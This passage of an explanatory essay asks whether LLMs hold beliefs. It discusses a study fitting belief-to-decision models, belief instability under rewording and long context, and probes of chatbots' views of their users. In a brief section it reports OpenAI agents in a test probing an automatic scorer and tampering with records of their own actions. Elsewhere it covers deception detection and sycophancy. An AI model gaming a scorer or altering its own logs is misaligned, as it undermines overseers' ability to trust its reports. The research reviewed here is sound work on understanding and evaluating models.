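Here a is the LLM's answer (1 for yes), and Pr(a = 1 | z) is the probability of a yes given z. The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. α reflects the LLM's tendency to answer yes to this question, and β reflects how strongly its answer depends on z. The LLM's effective threshold is the value of z at which yes and no are equally likely, which occurs when logit(z) = −α/β.

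Here are the chances of a yes for three invented LLMs. For each, we chose α so that the effective threshold is 10%.

| β | z = 5% | z = 10% | z = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 18% | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 50% | Over 99.9% |

The first LLM is close to guessing, while the last almost always follows its threshold.

β has to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Without some restriction of this kind, the test would be empty, because the digits of a single number can encode any list of answers. An observer could then find a "belief" to fit any behaviour, just as she can find a goal to fit any fixed rule.

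The researchers estimated α and β for each question from some of the cases. For each new case, they worked out z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, using the decisions to predict the answers about likelihood.

### Strong models and weak ones

Smolin and Wilder tested nine LLMs, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They measured how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1. For the most capable LLMs, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in answers. Scores were much lower for weaker LLMs. A higher z made these LLMs more likely to say yes, but only weakly and unreliably, whereas the most capable ones came close to switching from no to yes at a single value of z.

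Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one made almost no difference to the predictions. If the LLMs' decisions had also depended on a second attitude, such as a dislike of betting that varied from patient to patient, the second number should have improved them.

In a harder test, the observer had never seen the LLM answer questions of the kind she had to predict. For this, Smolin and Wilder used one α and one β for all three ways of setting a standard:

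logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

τ is the threshold that the instruction implies, such as 10% for the bet that wins 9 points. The researchers fitted the formula to two of the three kinds of instruction and predicted answers to the third. They also fitted it to two domains and predicted the third, and then combined the two tests. For the strongest LLMs, the predictions still ordered the cases almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. They became much less accurate for weaker LLMs, whose answers depended more on the particular setting.

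An observer may not need all these questions, since for the best LLMs, asking directly for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance she could get from all the other answers. Weaker LLMs often responded differently to equivalent instructions. Many needed a higher z to accept a bet than to follow the matching threshold, as a cautious person might.

Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these weaker LLMs have degrees of belief but don't turn them into decisions exactly as instructed. This seems to credit the models with too much when β is small. If moving z from 5% to 20% raises the chance of a yes only from 41% to 60%, ascribing the belief does little to help an observer predict the answer.

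### Does the belief belong to the model or the conversation?

An LLM's answer can also depend on what it has already written. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder had two LLMs, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about how likely the fact was in each of 30 cases per domain. They collected five different pieces of reasoning about each case, then had the LLM continue each piece five separate times, giving a probability each time.

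Suppose one piece of reasoning about a patient focuses on his age and another on his healthy blood pressure. The five probabilities given after the first might all be near 30%, and the five given after the second near 12%. In the experiment, about half of the variation in the answers about a case typically came from differences in the reasoning that preceded them.

For each case, the researchers also took 20 pieces of reasoning and asked all 16 questions after each one. Answers that followed the same reasoning predicted one another best, sometimes by a wide margin, but answers that followed different reasoning usually still predicted one another to some extent. So if these LLMs have beliefs, they hold some of them across conversations and form others as they write. A driver who says "ChatGPT thinks I'm a bad driver" may be reporting an opinion that ChatGPT would reach in most conversations,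 or one that depends on how this conversation began.

### A driving score would pass the test

Tesla's scoring software could pass Smolin and Wilder's main test if a programmer added a few lines of code. Its figure for the invented driver, 0.706 collisions per million miles, implies about a 6.8% chance of at least one collision in the next 100,000 miles, assuming that collisions happen independently at a constant rate. The added code would use this percentage to answer the 16 questions. The software would answer yes at the 5% threshold, take the bet that wins 19 points, and answer no at 10%. For a driver with zeros throughout, the chance would be 3.2%, and the software would answer no to every question with a set standard.

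One number would predict all the answers perfectly, so the software would do better than any LLM in the study. But the extra lines only compare a percentage with a list of thresholds. They give us no new reason to think the software believes anything, and passing the test wouldn't give it beliefs if it had none before.

Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that LLMs have beliefs. But the results are more informative about LLMs than they would be about the software, whose programmer made every answer depend on one number. LLMs learn from text, and no programmer wrote a rule that ties their bets to their medical advice. Their answers could have been unrelated, and in the weaker LLMs they nearly are.

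An LLM also handles a wider range of cases than Tesla's formula. It can take a patient's profile or an argument between Werewolf players as ordinary text, while the formula can use neither. Nobody has a formula as short as Tesla's that predicts an LLM's answers from a patient's profile, so ascribing a degree of belief to the LLM helps predict those answers when no other simple description can.

Still, the 16 questions about a case all concern the same yes-or-no fact. People's beliefs also have to fit with one another, and Werewolf can be used to test this. In one of the study's games, the doctor knows that two of the six other living players are werewolves, so the six probabilities should add up to 2, an average of one in three. If new evidence raises the probability for one player, Jamie, to 0.9, the average for the other five should fall to 0.22. An LLM that changed its mind about Jamie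 but not about the others could pass Smolin and Wilder's test for each player separately, even though its six beliefs would contradict one another. The scoring software has only one belief about the driver, so it can't contradict itself in this way.

### When the context changes

Smolin and Wilder kept the description of each case the same and changed the question. Other researchers have changed the context and found LLMs much less steady. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) wanted clear examples of LLMs trying to deceive people, so that they could test a detector. To label an example as deception, a researcher has to know what the LLM believes. They adopt Dennett's view of belief and find that an LLM's beliefs are "not stable" and depend on context far more than those of people or animals.

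Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and they found it very hard to make it drop the claim without strong evidence or special prompts. They think the instruction more likely changed what Gemini believed about itself than led it to lie, though the designer of a lie detector might label the claim a lie. When they told Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen, the claim was less persistent.

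They contrast this with MASK, a test of honesty that often gives an LLM a role to play. In one scenario, the LLM plays a secret service agent who must answer the president's questions about a security breach. Gemini replied with a false assurance, but also described the agent's stiff posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When the researchers told models in such roles that they could stop, the models almost always went back to their own identity. An observer who saw only the false assurance couldn't tell whether Gemini was lying, was writing fiction, or had come to believe what it said.

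Smith and colleagues use a triangle of beliefs, desires and actions to explain the difficulty. Anyone who knows two can often work out the third. If a hungry dog runs to the kitchen, it probably believes there is food there. Observers are often unsure of both a chatbot's beliefs and its desires. In an ordinary conversation, they also can't compare what it says with what it does, because it only talks.

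This helps explain why Smolin and Wilder got such clear results. Their instructions gave the value of each outcome, so they had less need to guess what the LLM wanted. LLMs that act outside a conversation also give observers more evidence. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face during a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Some also tried to alter the records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got their answers. OpenAI hadn't set up that check, so the tampering makes sense only in light of the false belief. But the investigators could read the agents' written reasoning and were explaining past events. The evidence would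 be stronger if someone correctly predicted that the agents would stop tampering once they learned there was no check.

Small changes in wording can also change an LLM's answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 LLMs on factual and mathematical questions, using rewordings that the researchers had checked to make sure they kept the same meaning. The LLMs often answered the original correctly and a rewording incorrectly, or the other way round. Chance doesn't explain this, because the researchers had turned off the randomness in how the LLMs choose words. If an LLM gives the right date for a battle under one wording and the wrong date under another, it is hard to say that it believes either.

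*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found much more consistency. Five families of recent LLMs each gave the same moral verdict before and after rewording on at least nine of ten scenarios. With only ten scenarios, though, the true rates could be much lower. Rewording may also change two-option verdicts less often than factual answers, because an LLM can repeat a verdict without recalling anything precise.

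Long conversations can shift an LLM's stated beliefs further. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, report that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4's shifted by 27.2% on political issues after it read texts from the opposing side. People change their minds after discussions too, so these shifts aren't by themselves evidence that LLMs lack beliefs. But an observer who learns an LLM's opinion at the start of a conversation can't safely assume that it will hold the same opinion at the end.

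*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a guessing game to test whether an LLM can keep something in mind without stating it. The LLM secretly picks a target from a list and answers yes-or-no questions from someone trying to guess it. After each turn, the researchers check which target the LLM would now name. As with the invented name "Marion Starlight", the LLM could give consistent answers without having settled on a target. An observer who ascribed to it a belief about the target would then predict its final answer badly.

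### Does a chatbot have a view of its user?

A driver who complains that ChatGPT thinks badly of her assumes it has a view of her that affects its answers. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for such views in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model. They had LLMs write thousands of conversations in which an imaginary user had a certain age, gender, education or social class. They then trained probes, simple programs that read the user's attributes from the model's internal activity, much as other researchers had read the Othello board.

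They also changed the activity directly, for example from "college" to "some schooling", and compared the answers. For each attribute they used 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. Another LLM, GPT-4, judged which answer suited which user.

| Attribute | Accuracy of the best probe for reading it | GPT-4 matched the altered answers correctly |
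|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 100% |
| Social class | 97% | 97% |

The probes' accuracy is weak evidence that the model represents its user. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a program to guess the same attributes from short strings of text in the conversations, without looking inside the model. It was right 92% to 98% of the time. The conversations were written to reveal the attribute, so anything that registers their wording can predict it. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy neither establishes nor rules out such a representation.

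This criticism doesn't apply to the altered answers, because the researchers kept the wording the same and changed only the chatbot's inner activity. When they asked about getting to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's social class to low, it said no direct flights were available. A travel agent who thought a customer had little money might recommend the cheaper flight but would know that the direct one still existed, so changing the activity may have altered more than the chatbot's view of the user.

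In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to isolate that view better. They start with an LLM's answers to questions about a user after a real conversation, which may be wrong about the actual person. They compress the LLM's internal activity after the conversation into 128 numbers and add these to a second copy of the LLM that hasn't seen the conversation. They then adjust the compression until the copy gives the same answers. Any information the copy has about this particular user must have come through the 128 numbers.

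Holmov and colleagues then changed the numbers to see how the model's answers would change. In Llama-3.1-8B, this switched 78% of the answers about the chosen attribute, for example from male to female. Changing the uncompressed activity switched 21%, and a random change of the same size switched 13%. The new view of the user also affected other answers, including a film recommendation and the main character of a story. In some cases, changing the intent the LLM attributed to the user changed whether it refused a harmful request.

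When the researchers altered one attribute in the LLM's view of the user, its answers about the others switched 37% of the time, so the view was not a neat set of separate beliefs. This may partly reflect stereotypes, since an LLM that takes a user to be older may also guess differently about her education. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) studies how LLMs draw such conclusions from stereotyped cues, such as a preference for beer. But the researchers' changes may also have disturbed the LLM in ways unrelated to its view of the user.

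Holmov and colleagues also found evidence for Garg's worry about obvious cues. They trained probes on messages in which users stated their attributes almost outright. On Llama, the probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on messages of the same kind but 0.43 on real conversations. Probes that used the 128 numbers scored 0.67 on real conversations.

A chatbot's guess about what its user wants is closer to an opinion of her than its guess about her age is. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked LLMs to describe the people who had sent them requests for personal advice. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions. The researchers used probes to find internal activity that correlated with these assumptions, and changed it to make the LLMs flatter their users less. They call the assumptions "intuitive shorthand"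 and say they don't mean to imply that LLMs have cognitive abilities. Like a driver who says her car hates her, they use a mental word without meaning it literally, but the word helped them find activity in the LLMs that they could change.

An LLM's description of its user predicts only part of how it treats her. *Social Priors* (2026) repeated the questions with 300 requests for advice and found a correlation of 0.31 between a model's description of the user's wishes and how much its reply validated her. That accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The correlation disappeared in a variant of the model with an "antisocial" view of users, but that variant's replies were more validating when it described the user as right.

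These studies give some support to the idea that a chatbot could have a view of its user as a driver. To test this, researchers could have a driver describe her hard braking, find the activity inside the model that accompanies the chatbot calling her careless, and reduce it without changing her words. They could then ask the chatbot whether she should drive home in the snow, whether a friend should lend her a car, and what she should cook for dinner. If the answers about driving became more favourable to her and the dinner suggestion stayed the same, it would be useful to say that the chatbot had thought her careless. If the chatbot stopped using the word "careless" but its other answers didn't change, its opinion would have been little more than a label, like the score of 78.
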